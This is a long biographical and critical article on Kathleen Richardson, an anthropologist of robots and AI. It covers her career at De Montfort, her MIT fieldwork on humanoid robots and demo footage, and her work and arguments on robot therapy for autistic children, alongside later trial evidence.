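# Kathleen Richardson, Anthropologist and Ethicist of Robots and AI

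## Who is Kathleen Richardson, and how did she reach her chair at De Montfort?

Kathleen Richardson is a social anthropologist who studies robots and artificial intelligence. She is Professor of Ethics and Culture of Robots and AI at De Montfort University (DMU) in Leicester, England. The public knows her mostly for the Campaign Against Sex Robots, which she launched with a colleague in September 2015. Before that, she did doctoral fieldwork among robot makers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and then researched robots for autistic children. Her books cover all of this work, and the latest is *Sex Robots* (2025).

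### Training in anthropology

Richardson earned a BA in anthropology and linguistics from University College London (UCL) in 1998 and an MSc in development planning from the Bartlett, UCL's school of architecture and planning, in 1999. She then earned an MPhil (2001) and a PhD (2008) at Cambridge, both in social anthropology. Her De Montfort University staff profile, *Professor Kathleen Richardson*, lists these degrees. None of the four is in computing, engineering or philosophy, which would be the more usual preparation for a job in computing ethics.

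Social anthropologists study how people live together, including who counts as family, who has power over whom, what people believe, and what they make and why. Their main method is ethnographic fieldwork, in which the researcher lives or works among the people being studied, usually for a year or more, joins in as far as they allow, and writes notes every day. This helps the researcher notice what people take too much for granted to mention in an interview, and how what they say they do differs from what they actually do. But one observer in one laboratory cannot tell how common an attitude is in other laboratories, and nobody can repeat the visit to check the findings.

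Anthropologists first used ethnographic fieldwork mostly in small societies far from home, but by the 1970s researchers had begun to use it to study scientists. A well-known early example is *Laboratory Life* (1979), which Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar wrote after Latour had spent nearly two years in a Californian biology laboratory. For her doctorate, Richardson did this kind of fieldwork among roboticists in MIT's Humanoid Robotics Lab, and her findings became her first book, *An Anthropology of Robots and AI* (2015).

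In May 2006 Richardson told the Cambridge Evening News, in an interview published as *Kathleen lets the robots take over* (2006), that she had started her doctorate "over five years ago", which would be at about the time of her MPhil. The occasion was the Cambridge Robot Project, a two-week public programme. Richardson had arranged for Cambridge students to perform *R.U.R.*, the Czech play of the early 1920s that introduced the word "robot". She also organised talks by academics, an exhibition of robot photographs from three countries, and a season of films from *The Golem* (1920) to *The Matrix* (1999). The Crucible Network's *Cambridge Robot Project*, an entry in a Cambridge research group's list of projects, describes the programme as building on the results of her PhD.

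So she was taking her research to a paying public two years before she had her doctorate and nine years before the campaign. In February 2007 she wrote about robot friendship for *New Scientist*, and that April she sat on a panel about robot rights at the London Science Museum's Dana Centre. Her list of engagements shows that her public work began well before 2015.

### From Cambridge to London

Richardson stayed at Cambridge for a time after her PhD, and in January 2009 she was Departmental Research Associate in the Department of Social Anthropology (The Brighton Salon, *Challenging relationships*, 2009). That month she spoke at a public discussion about love, companionship and robots with Blay Whitby, a Sussex lecturer who works on the ethics of robotics. In the same week she discussed her review of David Levy's *Love and Sex with Robots* on a robotics podcast (Robohub, *Human-robot love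 with David Levy and Kathleen Richardson*, 2009). Levy predicts in the book that people and robots will soon have real relationships, physical and emotional. Richardson debated him in Toronto seven years later.

Alongside her work on robots in these years, she gave papers about Facebook, which she treated as a kind of biography and social archive. One was a keynote at Salford in June 2008.

She then held a British Academy Postdoctoral Fellowship in UCL's anthropology department, where she studied therapeutic robots for autistic children. The academy, the United Kingdom's national body for the humanities and social sciences, describes these fellowships as three-year awards that let early-career researchers finish a significant piece of publishable work.

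Her biographies don't give the fellowship's dates. It came after the Cambridge job of January 2009 and, judging by the order in which she lists her posts, before DMU in 2014. The talks listed on her DMU profile narrow this a little. She spoke on "Challenging Sociality? Robots and Autism" to Cambridge's developmental psychiatry seminar in January 2010, spoke on the same topic to UCL's anthropology department that November, and gave a UCL lunchtime lecture in February 2011. My guess from these talks is that the fellowship ran from about 2010 to 2013, but a start in late 2009 would fit nearly as well.

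Alongside her autism work, Richardson wrote about the wider question of what robots were for. In June 2011 *Times Higher Education* published her long article on social robots, which are built to interact with people through speech, gaze or gesture rather than to do physical work. *Are friends electric?* (Richardson, 2011) opens with the case for these robots. In it, Maja Matarić, a robotics professor at the University of Southern California, argues that an ageing population will need more carers than exist. Richardson had given a seminar on robots and autism in that university's computer science department the year before.

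In 2013 she joined Digital Bridges, a project that the Arts and Humanities Research Council funded to bring Cambridge researchers together with Watford Palace Theatre. The theatre had commissioned three plays about digital technology: Stacey Gregg's *Override*, Gary Owen's *Perfect Match* and EV Crowe's *Virgin*. At Cambridge, Gregg worked with the project's leader, Jenna Ng, and a postdoctoral fellow, Anna Troisi, on a multimedia installation to accompany *Override*, in which a couple retreat from a world of human augmentation to have their baby. Richardson's role was to chair public discussions in Cambridge and Watford. CRASSH (2013), the university's humanities research centre, lists her as chair of the Cambridge discussion on 26 October, with the playwright, a psychodrama therapist and a campaigner against Google's camera glasses on the panel. Several of her biographies list the project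 alongside her research posts, although it was a smaller role than those.

### Dating the professorship

De Montfort University (DMU) has employed Richardson since 2014, according to *The Ethics of Sex Robots and Harms to Women and Girls*, its submission to the Research Excellence Framework, the periodic exercise that grades research at British universities. The submission also lists the European grant behind DREAM, a project on robot-enhanced therapy for autistic children, which began in April 2014. She started as Senior Research Fellow in the Ethics of Robotics and still held that title in September 2015, when the university announced her campaign in *DMU expert calls for ban on robots*.

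Biographical notes on the web contradict one another about when Richardson became a professor. The best evidence is two dated items from De Montfort University (DMU), which place her appointment to the chair between 17 February and 30 November 2017. The first, *Are we ready for robot relationships?*, advertised a campus debate and describes her as "Dr Richardson, a Senior Research Fellow". The British Academy's notice of the same event gives her the same rank. The second, *Channel 4 documentary to feature DMU professor's call for ban*, describes her as Professor of Ethics and Culture of Robots and AI.

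A few pages, however, describe her as a professor earlier than this. The web page for her Toronto debate, ideacity's *Love & Sex with Robots* (2016), describes her as "Dr." and, a few lines later, as "currently a professor" at DMU. Most likely, somebody wrote or revised the text some time after the event. A conference page from the same year, Aarhus University's *Kathleen Richardson*, lists her as a Senior Research Fellow, as does DMU's press office. DMU's submission to the research exercise can also mislead, because it puts her professorial title next to "2014–present", which are the dates of her employment, not of her professorship.

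Some notes are instead out of date. Her author profile at The Conversation, a news site for academics, lists her as a Senior Research Fellow with *Sex Robots* in press for 2018, but Polity published the book in September 2025. Even her DMU profile, still online in July 2026, lists conferences from 2016 under "forthcoming events" and places her in DREAM, a project that ended in 2018. For any fact about her career that depends on a date, a news item dated to the day is more reliable than a biography.

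### An anthropologist in a computing school

Richardson holds her chair in DMU's School of Computer Science and Informatics and does her research at the university's Centre for Computing and Social Responsibility. The centre, founded in 1995, studies how computing affects people and what those who build computer systems owe to everyone else. She teaches computing ethics, along with theory and methods.

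This is an unusual place to find an anthropologist. British computing degrees usually include some ethics, partly because the professional body that accredits them expects it, and the teaching tends to cover privacy, data protection, intellectual property, software failures and codes of conduct. The teachers are mostly computer scientists, philosophers or lawyers, who ask what a professional ought to do in a given case. An anthropologist is more likely to begin by asking what the builders think a person is and how that idea shapes the machine. Richardson, for example, objects to the idea of a relationship that the makers of sex robots draw on, so making the robots safer or more private would not answer her objection.

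The arrangement also affects who judges her work. DMU entered her research on sex robots in the 2021 exercise under Unit of Assessment 11, which is computer science and informatics, although the exercise had a separate unit for anthropology. Several of the papers it cites came out in places where computing people would see them: a newsletter of the Association for Computing Machinery, and the *Technology and Society Magazine* of the engineers' institute IEEE. (The document is DMU's own case for the importance of her work, and the university wrote it to earn a good grade.)

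Richardson also disagrees with much of anthropology. On her DMU profile she calls her approach "humanistic anthropology" and contrasts it with schools that, in her view, push the human being out of the centre. These include actor-network theory, which Latour helped to develop after his laboratory study and which describes people and objects in the same terms, as participants in a network. They also include the anthropologies of cyborgs and of relations between species. She argues that these schools play down power, and she holds to "a profound ontological difference between persons and things", meaning that the two differ in what they are and that nobody can measure the worth of one against the other.

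That is a philosophical commitment, which fieldwork could not have established. An ethnographer who lives among roboticists for a year can report that some of them regard people as complicated machines, but that would not show whether they are mistaken. Much of what Richardson has argued since her doctorate depends on whether they are.

### Editor, adviser and group director

Since 2015 she has sat on the advisory board of *AI & Society*, a journal about the social and cultural side of artificial intelligence. She also edited a special issue of the journal, which included her 2019 paper on the philosopher Martin Buber. In 2016 she served on the scientific committee of a meeting on machine ethics and machine law, and by May 2019 she was a member of REELER, a European Union project on responsible robot design. *DMU researcher brings robot experts together to debate ethical practice* (Cowan,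 2019) describes robotics firms coming to Leicester for a REELER research session on why some robots fail and how companies weigh profit against ethics.

Her main editorial job is the Palgrave book series *Social and Cultural Studies of Robots and AI*, which she edits with Teresa Heffernan, a professor of English at St. Mary's University in Halifax, Canada. An earlier third editor, Cathrine Hasse of Aarhus University, appears in Palgrave's *Call for Proposals* but not on the current series page. The editors asked for books that combined the humanities and social sciences with engineering and computer science. The books range from a study of the Iraq War as a laboratory for algorithmic thinking to a collection on responsible AI in Africa.

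Richardson's second book, *Challenging Sociality* (2018), came out in this series, as did *Man-Made Women*, a volume with Charlotta Odlind listed by the Norwegian bookseller Ark. Academics often publish in series they edit, and DMU states that *Challenging Sociality* and the Buber paper were both peer reviewed. But Richardson helped run both the series and the special issue, so publication in them is not an outside endorsement of her ideas.

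At DMU she has also directed a research group called WERAID (Women, Ethics, Robots, AI and Data). She already had the title of director when she spoke at a seminar at ART-AI, a doctoral training centre (*The Robotic production of Dead-End Relationships*, 2021). A year later, the hosts of her Oxford talk still described WERAID as "a new research group at DMU" (Oxford Internet Institute, *Sex Robots*, 2022).

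Richardson still held the chair in mid-2026. In March she gave an online lecture for Vienna's technical university, and the speaker page, TU Wien's *Kathleen Richardson*, gives her full DMU title. In June she lectured in Germany, and TU Darmstadt's *Exploring Love with Robots and AI* (2026) also lists her as a De Montfort professor. Her own website, *The Politics of Love*, gives the post as current, though the page is undated. WERAID does not appear in any of the three, so her directorship is certain only for 2021 and 2022. The DMU profile gives no end date for her seat on the *AI & Society* board, but it gives none for her place in DREAM either, so the seat may not be current.

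## What did she find in MIT's robot laboratories?

Richardson was a visiting researcher in the Humanoid Robotics Lab, part of MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. In *Challenging Sociality* (2018), she dates the fieldwork to 2003 and 2004. She gives the people, places and robots pseudonyms, following anthropologists' rules on confidentiality, so it is hard for anyone else to match an observation to a particular machine. It is easier to establish what the MIT lab was trying to build, because its members published a good deal about it.

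### A robot head that needed looking after

The group had been building humanoids for a decade when she arrived. Adams, Breazeal and colleagues explain in *Humanoid Robots* that they began in 1993 because they wanted a robot for exploring theories of human intelligence. They wanted it to act independently and safely among people, and to interact with them through the social cues people already use with one another.

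Cynthia Breazeal began work on the robot Kismet in 1997 in Rodney Brooks's group. Kismet was only a head, with big blue eyes, lips, ears and eyebrows, and about fifteen computers ran it from behind a wall. Breazeal modeled its learning on child development, so the robot would start out helpless and learn from a patient caretaker. She gave it features that tend to make adults want to look after a child.

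Kismet's face also served an engineering purpose. If someone held an object too close for the cameras to see properly, Kismet backed away a little. The person usually took this as a sign to move back too, which increased the distance further. Breazeal called the effect "social amplification". She told MIT News, in *MIT team building social robot*, that a machine that could draw on the way people teach one another might not need programmers to write every piece of its behaviour.

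Companionship was secondary to Breazeal's main stated purpose, which was to build a machine that learned, and sociability was a way to get it. But she was pleased when visitors told her that it was "really jarring" to see her switch Kismet off, and she considered that reaction critical to the design. In the summer of 2001, Turkle, Breazeal and colleagues introduced sixty children aged 8 to 13 to Kismet and its larger relative Cog. In *Encounters with Kismet and Cog*, they called the robots "relational artifacts", meaning objects that present themselves as having states of mind that social contact can affect. Researchers at the lab therefore had a name for what troubled Richardson before she arrived there two years later.

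Richardson had assumed that the humanlike robots engineers were making would lighten people's work and leave them freer, as Julie Bindel (2025) recounts in *The disturbing allure of sex robots*, drawing on the introduction to Richardson's latest book. It took her about six months to see that the robots were instead for emotional company, according to The Brighton Salon's report of her 2009 talk. She said there that a robot with a friendly face had at first made her feel that "all my childhood fantasies would come true".

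MIT had already publicised the purpose, so nobody had hidden it from her. She brought the idea of the robot as a worker with her. Her tone has also changed over the years. In 2006 she told the Cambridge Evening News that it was "interesting" that many of the researchers thought of human beings as more sophisticated machines. Bindel, writing nineteen years later, describes her as shocked. Richardson describes a journey that began "mostly within mechanical notions of the human" and ended with her rejecting them entirely, which suggests that the fieldwork did not turn her against the roboticists at once. In 2006 the programme for her Cambridge robot events was still on the MIT laboratory's web server.

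### How a robot comes to work on film

Richardson's most concrete finding concerns the demonstration, or "demo". Roboticists film their machines and show the footage to examiners, funding agencies and the public, most of whom will never see the robot on an ordinary day. *Partial artefacts*, her 2009 conference paper, describes what happens before the film is ready.

A researcher programs the robot to perform some action. It often malfunctions, and the researcher repeats the attempt until one works on camera. While the robot still cannot perform the action, the researcher acts out its part. When the researchers show their footage, they emphasise the takes in which the robot did what they intended, so outsiders see a working, intelligent product.

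None of this is necessarily dishonest. A film of one successful take is good evidence that the robot managed the action once, but it doesn't show how often the robot fails. A machine that succeeds once in forty attempts can produce the same film as one that succeeds every time. An examiner might ask about the failure rate, but a television audience probably wouldn't. Acting out the robot's part also has an innocent use, since roboticists use their own bodies to plan how a machine should move.

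Richardson's abstract gives no count of takes or failures, so we can't tell from it how bad the problem was, but later fieldwork suggests that it wasn't unique to MIT. *The fabrication of humanoid robots* (Kalthoff and Link, 2025) describes twelve weeks of fieldwork in three German laboratories, where a roboticist tried to get a robot to open a cabinet. He measured the door with a folding rule, sketched its movement, turned the sketch into equations and the equations into code. The gripper then slipped off the handle and banged against the cabinet, and he said "Shh, shh, shh" to it. Another time, a researcher shouted a warning to a colleague before the gripper moved about two millimetres, because neither could be sure what it would do.

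Kalthoff and Link conclude that the robots' apparent autonomy depends on extensive human labour. This supports Richardson's account of the failures, but not her account of the choice of footage. *Producing Humans* (2022), Veling's doctoral thesis in anthropology, gives better support for her account of the importance of demos. The team Veling visited at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh spent "a disproportionate amount of their days" showing robots to the media, schools and potential funders.

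### Making a robot by taking something away

In a 2010 article for the anthropology journal *Etnofoor*, Richardson gave a more theoretical account of how roboticists put themselves into their machines, using the terms mimesis (copying) and alterity (otherness). A humanoid robot has to resemble its makers but remains different from them, and she argued that roboticists produce the likeness and the difference together, through "disabling techniques". Roderick (2023), in *Autism Robot Therapy, Remediation, and Mimetic Disabling*, quotes her as saying that these techniques create "new forms of symmetry and alterity between humans and machines".

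The researchers Richardson observed at MIT were reading studies of disability, illness and difference while they built their humanoids, and some wondered whether autism could offer an insight into the "mind" of a robot. One paper, "Implementing Models of Autism with a Humanoid Robot", applied concepts from autism to robotics and vice versa. A robot has some human abilities and lacks others, so a designer looking for a human model may choose people whom psychologists describe as lacking an ability. The robot then seems closer to being human, because it resembles some actual people. Richardson objects that the comparison makes it seem "as if people with disabilities and differences are somehow not fully human".

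That doesn't follow from the borrowing alone. Psychologists have long studied how minds work by looking at people who have lost an ability or never had it. They can do so without thinking less of those people, and the same may be true of roboticists who use their results. Her case is stronger when the comparison is reversed, because once a robot has served as a model of autism, it is easy to start describing an autistic child as robotic. Roderick considers this possibility in the clinic rather than the laboratory, and fears that a therapy robot's less-than-human status could pass to the patient.

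### Why a machine can seem like someone

Anthropologists use the word "animism" for ways of life in which animals, objects or places can be persons. They have mostly applied it to peoples who live far from any robotics laboratory, but Richardson applied it to humanoid machines in *Technological Animism*, a chapter in a volume that also covers the Eveny of Siberia and the peoples of Native Amazonia. She argues that a robot seems like a person because of a combination of engineering, fiction and the ideas people already hold about what a person is. When a mechanical head turns towards a visitor who grew up with film robots, for example, much of her impression that it is a person comes from the films.

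Her subtitle calls this personhood "uncanny". In 1970 the roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested that people warm to robots as the robots become more humanlike, but recoil when the likeness is close and still imperfect. Richardson puts more weight on the encounter itself. In her account, the unease comes when people look closely at a robot and have to deal with it as a material thing.

Her term conflates what designers put into a robot with what other people see in it. *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) distinguishes the two, using "anthropomimesis" for humanlike features that developers design and "anthropomorphism" for humanlike qualities that users perceive. Kismet's eyes are a clear case of anthropomimesis. People who name a motorbike can anthropomorphize it even if the manufacturer gave it no humanlike features.

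The difference affects how far designers are to blame. If robots seem like persons mainly because of how they are designed, designers could stop making them that way. But if people would respond this way to almost anything that moves, a plainer robot would solve less than Richardson hopes. Jones, in *What makes a robot 'social'?*, looks at another influence, the rhetoric that presents humanoid robots as social agents. Voss, in *More Than Machines?*, finds that scientists, engineers and journalists talk about robots as if they were alive, despite knowing that robots aren't. She thinks people can handle this if they are reflective and pragmatic, a much calmer view than Richardson's.

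### From the factory to the family

Richardson's history of the robot begins with Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (*Rossum's Universal Robots*), first performed in 1921. In the play, a society mass-produces robots to do its work. Someone changes the formula, and the robots that can feel become conscious and rebel against their masters. Čapek's robots were flesh and blood, and other artists of the 1920s and 1930s gave the robot its metal body.

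She had Cambridge students perform this play in May 2006, over four evenings at Michaelhouse in the city centre, with a talk before each performance. She told the Cambridge Evening News that she wanted to go back to the source. People had come to associate robots with artificial intelligence and science fiction films, and she thought they had lost sight of the play's concern with political rebellion and human freedom.

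Richardson's *An Anthropology of Robots and AI* (2015) follows the robot from the worker of the 1920s to the companion of the 2000s. Its subtitle begins with "Annihilation Anxiety", the fear that machines will destroy human beings or take away what distinguishes them. In Brighton in 2009, she had said that robots had been associated with annihilation, both physical and psychological, since Čapek's time. The rebellion in *R.U.R.* is the physical threat. Her MIT material offers a psychological one in a researcher's belief that people are only complicated machines. If he is right, nothing fundamental separates a person from a robot.

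The book's first three chapters are "Revolutionary Robots", "Out of Body Minds" and "Social Robots", the last about the kind of robot she had found at MIT. The fourth, "The Gender of the Geek", is about the people who make robots, and the sixth, "Fantasy and Robots", is about the imagination. She discusses fiction throughout because she thinks it helps shape what roboticists do in the laboratory and isn't merely something outsiders project onto their work.

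The later chapters use psychological language. The fifth is titled "The Dissociated Robot", and dissociation is the psychological term for being cut off from one's own feelings or surroundings. The conclusion, "Loving the Attachment Wounded Robot", draws on attachment theory, which she used much more in her work on autism. This interpretation goes well beyond the demo. Fieldwork can record how roboticists talk about people, but it is weak evidence for the claim that their machines express some injury in human attachment, which is closer to a diagnosis.

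Her history also fits humanoid robots better than robots in general. As someone in the Brighton audience pointed out, plenty of robots were working in production all along. Factories did not replace them with companion robots, but a group of ambitious researchers changed what they wanted a humanlike machine to be for.

### How far one laboratory can stand for robotics

The Humanoid Robotics Lab was not typical, but it was influential. Breazeal later founded the Personal Robots Group at MIT's Media Lab and a company to sell Jibo, a robot for the family home. The interviewer in MIT's *Cynthia Breazeal MS '93, ScD '00* calls her 2002 book, *Designing Sociable Robots*, a seminal work in the field. Aaron Edsinger worked on vision software for Kismet and Cog as a student. His company, Meka, later made robot heads with expressive eyes and ears, which researchers across the United States used to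 build "sociable" robots, according to R&D World.

Other laboratories differ from MIT's despite its influence. Veling spent three and a half years, from 2016 to 2019, moving between robotics sites in Ireland, Britain and the United States, and talked with more than a hundred people. At Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, roboticists saw themselves as heirs to the founders of artificial intelligence and echoed a remark often credited to MIT's Marvin Minsky, that humans are "meat machines". The researchers she met at Heriot-Watt carefully distanced themselves from talk of imminent humanlike intelligence. The Dublin team, her main subject, saw themselves more as entrepreneurs than academics and had involved possible users since the earliest prototypes of their care robot.

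So the belief that Richardson found striking in 2003 outlasted her visit, and some researchers outside MIT held it too. But it seems strongest among those who trace their intellectual roots to the field's American pioneers, and her fieldwork can't show how widely roboticists elsewhere share it.

Later ethnographers have made uneven use of Richardson's 2015 book. Veling says she builds particularly on Richardson and Lucy Suchman. Kalthoff and Link don't cite Richardson, though they write that social and cultural studies know little about how ideas of the human get into robots, which is more or less the subject of her book. Their article appeared in *AI & Society*, whose advisory board Richardson joined in 2015.

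The comparison with Suchman suggests that fieldwork may not settle the larger argument. Both studied humanoid robots at MIT in the early 2000s, and both think that such machines reveal what their makers believe about people. Yet Veling describes their theories of how humans and machines relate as conflicting. Suchman thinks that arrangements of people and machines together produce the capacity to act, while Richardson wants to attribute that capacity only to people.

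### Do machines act?

That disagreement runs through the anthropology of technology. In actor-network theory, which Latour developed with Michel Callon and John Law in the 1980s, agency comes from the interactions between people and things, and nobody has it alone. Donna Haraway used the cyborg, part human and part machine, as a political figure. She hoped that blurring the line between the two would weaken other boundaries that oppress people, including those of gender. In *The ethnography of robots*, Geiger (2012) goes further and proposes studying the culture of the robots themselves instead of that of the people who build and program them.

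Richardson thinks all this gets the direction of influence wrong. Robots "do not shape people; they reflect them," she writes, and real change has to come from the relations between people. She had already suggested in Brighton that Haraway and the robot makers shared the project of breaking down the boundary between humans and machines. The pairing is provocative because Haraway wanted to free people from old categories, while the MIT team had funding from the US Navy and the Defense Department.

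Her own evidence makes it hard to hold that artefacts only reflect human relations. Because the robot breaks down in the demo, a researcher spends hours on repeated takes and ends up performing in its place. An actor-network theorist would say that the machine has plainly changed what people do, and that this is all "agency" need mean. She also concedes in the same foreword that whoever controls the making of artefacts has more control over "the relations that people can have between each other", which, if true, means that artefacts also help shape those relations.

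Richardson has a good reply that doesn't depend on the mirror. A stuck gripper changes someone's afternoon, but it has no wants and isn't accountable to anyone, unlike the people who chose the project, paid for it and selected the footage. A description that puts them on the same level as the gripper makes them harder to hold responsible. Veling's fieldwork gives this position some support. Much of the literature she builds on treats the boundary between human and robot as dissolving. She found that it does in places, but she also found a lasting asymmetry between the two, which she attributes to the living body that people have and robots lack. Richardson looks for the difference in the bond between one person and another, and she could learn much less about that from her time among the roboticists than from her next subject, children and the people who care for them.

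## What did her research on robots for autistic children show?

Autism is a developmental condition that affects how people communicate and relate to others, and it varies widely from person to person. For more than twenty years, roboticists have been building social robots to teach autistic children skills such as imitation and turn-taking. They usually argue that these children have a special affinity with mechanical things, so a child who finds people confusing may learn more easily from a robot. Richardson examined that idea during her British Academy fellowship, which she dates to 2009–2012, and then watched a European project put it into practice.

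### The supposed affinity with machines

In *Challenging Sociality*, Richardson traces the idea to the psychiatrist Leo Kanner, who first described autism in 1943. Kanner thought the children's basic disorder was an inability to relate to people in the ordinary way, and he wrote that the autistic child "has a good relation to objects." The modern version comes from the Cambridge psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen, who distinguishes empathising (sensing what others feel) from systemising (working out the rules by which something behaves). In his theory, autistic people find empathising hard and are drawn to systemising, so a robot ought to suit them because it follows rules.

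Richardson rejects this picture. She writes that the autistic people she has met do not lack empathy, and she objects to Baron-Cohen treating autism as an extreme form of masculinity because she thinks this explains away male violence. She also argues that robot therapy "can only make sense within a machine model of autism", a model that flattens the distinction between humans and machines. This claim seems too strong. A therapist might use a robot because it can repeat an exercise fifty times, or because children like it, without believing that the children resemble machines.

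### The robot and the toy crane

In 2011 Richardson took part in an experiment at a specialist school for autistic children in London. An autism expert designed it, and a British university's robotics group provided a humanoid robot. Over three months the researchers ran a set play protocol and then encouraged the children to play with either the robot or a toy crane. An independent researcher coded the videotapes for social behaviour and found no significant difference between the children who had the robot and those who had the crane. The team decided the experiment had not been rigorous enough, treated the results as void and never published them.

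Richardson's summary of this small experiment does not identify the robot or give the number of children or their scores, so readers cannot tell whether the robot made no difference or there were too few children to detect one. The experiment compared a humanlike robot with a crane, which is also a machine, so anyone who believes autistic children have an affinity for machines would expect them to like the crane too. It tested whether a humanlike robot does more good than another machine, and did not compare either with a human partner.

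The result is more useful as evidence about research on robots and autism. "Where do all those failed experiments go?" Richardson asks. A systematic review from December 2025, *Application of Artificial Intelligence Tools for Social and Psychological Enhancement of Students*, found positive, though varied, outcomes in every robot study it covered. If other teams also leave disappointing results unpublished, reviews will make the robots look more effective than they are. This one case shows that such results can go unpublished, but not how often they do.

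### How DREAM worked

In most earlier studies, a hidden person controlled the robot, a setup roboticists call "Wizard of Oz". DREAM, the project on robot-enhanced therapy that Richardson joined at De Montfort, aimed to reduce that labour. The University of Skövde in Sweden, which coordinated the project, describes the goal on its staff page *Erik Billing* as a robot that can operate by itself for limited periods while a psychotherapist supervises. *The DREAM Dataset* (Billing, Belpaeme and colleagues, 2020) lists affiliations that include Plymouth, Portsmouth, the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, Babeş-Bolyai University in Romania and SoftBank Robotics, then the maker of the small humanoid robot Nao. De Montfort was responsible for the ethics work, and Richardson was an ethics adviser.

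In a session, the child sat at a table facing Nao while cameras and depth sensors tracked the child's gaze, movements and voice. Software estimated how well the child was doing and whether they were still engaged, then proposed the robot's next action from a script that therapists had written. The therapist could choose a different action before the robot moved.

The sessions taught imitation, turn-taking and joint attention (attending to the same thing as another person, for instance by following their gaze). The method came from applied behaviour analysis (ABA), in which a therapist breaks a skill into small steps, prompts the child to try each one and rewards success. Some parents the ethics team interviewed already thought ABA was "robotic", even with a human therapist.

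### A social model of autism

DREAM's plan of work assumed that autistic children prefer to interact with non-human agents. Richardson, Coeckelbergh and colleagues, who worked on the project, challenged that assumption in *Robot Enhanced Therapy for Children with Autism (DREAM)* (2018). Mark Coeckelbergh and Kutoma Wakunuma worked with Richardson at De Montfort. The other five authors, Erik Billing, Tom Ziemke, Pablo Gómez, Bram Vanderborght and Tony Belpaeme, were from the universities developing the system.

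The social model of disability attributes disability to how society treats people rather than to a defect in the individual. Richardson and her co-authors don't adopt its most extreme form, which holds that disability is entirely a social construct. They accept that autistic children have real difficulties, some neurological, but argue that the children have "a different sociality, rather than an absent one".

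The ethics team interviewed four parents whose children were receiving the robot therapy, eight other parents of autistic children, two autistic children and several professionals. They also observed experiments in Romania and a social group in Leicester for adults with Asperger's. All the parents said their children enjoyed computers. But in the experiments the children tried to keep their parents close, and spent more time near them than on any game or activity. Adults in the Leicester group chose to attend workshops on questions such as what makes a good friend. Some had wanted friends at school but were bullied instead, which suggests another reason an autistic child might turn to machines.

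The paper argues that designers should first consider the child's attachments to parents and other caregivers, and not assume that the child will prefer a robot's company. They should also allow for differences between autistic children instead of offering them all the same robot, and involve parents and autistic adults in the work. Finally, they should stop comparing autistic people with robots. The paper quotes one such comparison by a cognitive scientist: "Almost all robots are autistic; very few humans are."

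The sample was only twelve parents, and the team started from the belief that autistic children form strong attachments. Even so, the observations are hard to reconcile with a general preference for objects over people. They don't rule out a narrower preference for robots over therapists, since a child who loves their mother may still be bored by a stranger who wants to practise turn-taking.

### What the trials found

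DREAM's clinicians began with 11 children aged three to five, who each had eight sessions with a human partner and eight with a remote-controlled robot, in random order. In turn-taking, the children seemed to gain at least as much with the robot as with the human. Joint attention was about the same with both for most of them. Most could already imitate well, and the robot did not improve their imitation.

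The clinicians then recruited 27 children for a randomised trial comparing the supervised robot with standard human therapy. Twenty-one had finished by the time the project reported in 2019. Both groups improved at imitation and turn-taking but not at joint attention, with no significant difference between them. With so few children, that is weak evidence that the two treatments are equally good.

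On 24 December 2025, Daniel David, a Babeş-Bolyai psychologist who had worked on DREAM, and his colleagues published two larger trials in *Science Robotics*. HealthDay's *Robot assisted therapy beneficial for children with autism* (2026) reports that in one trial, 69 children with an average age of 4.4 had 12 sessions in a clinic. In the other, 63 children with an average age of 5.9 had five sessions with simpler equipment meant for schools and homes. Outcomes in both matched those of standard treatment. The children in the clinic were also more engaged with the robot, as measured by smiling and eye contact, according to The Star's *Robots are teaching autistic children social skills and it's actually working* (2026).

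That is a success for the approach Richardson doubted, but the researchers acknowledged that neither trial had a group that received no therapy. Young children develop quickly, so two treatments could look equally good even if neither helped much.

In a Dutch trial, *A randomized controlled trial of the effects of dog-assisted…*, Van Der Steen, Kamphorst and Griffioen (2025) assigned 65 children with autism or Down syndrome to five sessions with a dog, five with a robot dog, or no treatment. *Emerging information technologies across the autism service and prevention continuum*, a September 2026 review, reports that the live dog produced greater gains in emotional attunement and regulation than the robot or no treatment. Some children still responded strongly to the robot. The trial is probably the best experimental support for Richardson's view that a living partner offers something a machine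 doesn't, although it tested a dog rather than a person.

Other recent results favour robots. In *Sally and… Cozmo?* (2025), Ghiglino, Floris and colleagues gave 14 autistic children both standard therapy and training with a therapist-controlled toy robot. The children improved more with the robot, both in recognising emotions and in understanding what other people believe. In *Using a socially assistive robot to improve attention in children* (2026), all four children preferred the robot-led sessions, and they made more eye contact with the robot than with the human instructor. These results are some evidence for an affinity with robots, at least when the alternative is an instructor.

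The pooled figures are less certain. *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, a meta-analysis from June 2026, combined five randomised studies of social and communication skills in a total of 151 autistic children. The average result favoured the robots by 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate effect, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.52 to 1.42, so the true effect could be anything from a moderate harm to a very large benefit. Han, Weng and Xu (2026), in *Artificial intelligence, autism care, and health equity*, find limited evidence on long-term outcomes, on whether children use the skills elsewhere, and on whether autistic people find the therapy acceptable. Whether children use the skills elsewhere matters most, because the therapy uses a machine to prepare them for interacting with people.

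### Why a robot cannot be a "Thou"

Richardson's theoretical objection would apply even if the trials had gone better. It starts from attachment theory, which the psychiatrist John Bowlby developed from the 1950s. According to this theory, children develop through close bonds with particular people, beginning with their caregivers. Richardson stresses that when a child is distressed, the caregiver soothes them, and over time the child internalises this comfort and can draw on it when the caregiver is away.

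She then turns to the philosopher Martin Buber, whose *I and Thou* appeared in German in 1923. Buber described two attitudes. In I-It, a person treats the other as something to use or observe, while in I-Thou, a person meets the other with their whole being and is met in return. The other can be a person in either attitude, because Buber noted that "He" or "She" can replace "It". Richardson combined Buber's ideas with attachment theory in what she calls I-you attachment, a mutual relationship between persons. She made the case for Buber in a 2019 article in *AI & Society*, "The human relationship in the ethics of robotics".

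From these she concludes that a robot cannot be a substitute attachment figure. A robot might detect crying and play a soothing phrase, but it cannot care about the child or be changed by the meeting, so the relationship is one-way however well the machine performs. Richardson calls a machine presented as this kind of partner a "relational other". De Montfort University summarises her position as a warning against treating robots as normal substitutes for "intimate attachment others".

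Buber does not fully support Richardson here, since he thought a person could meet even a tree as a Thou. Attachment research also shows that the young can cling to an object. In Harry Harlow's experiments of the 1950s, infant monkeys spent most of their time on a cloth-covered dummy, even when a wire one supplied the milk. But monkeys raised with dummies grew up socially disturbed, which supports Richardson on the most important point, that an infant can become attached to an artefact without getting from it what a caregiver provides.

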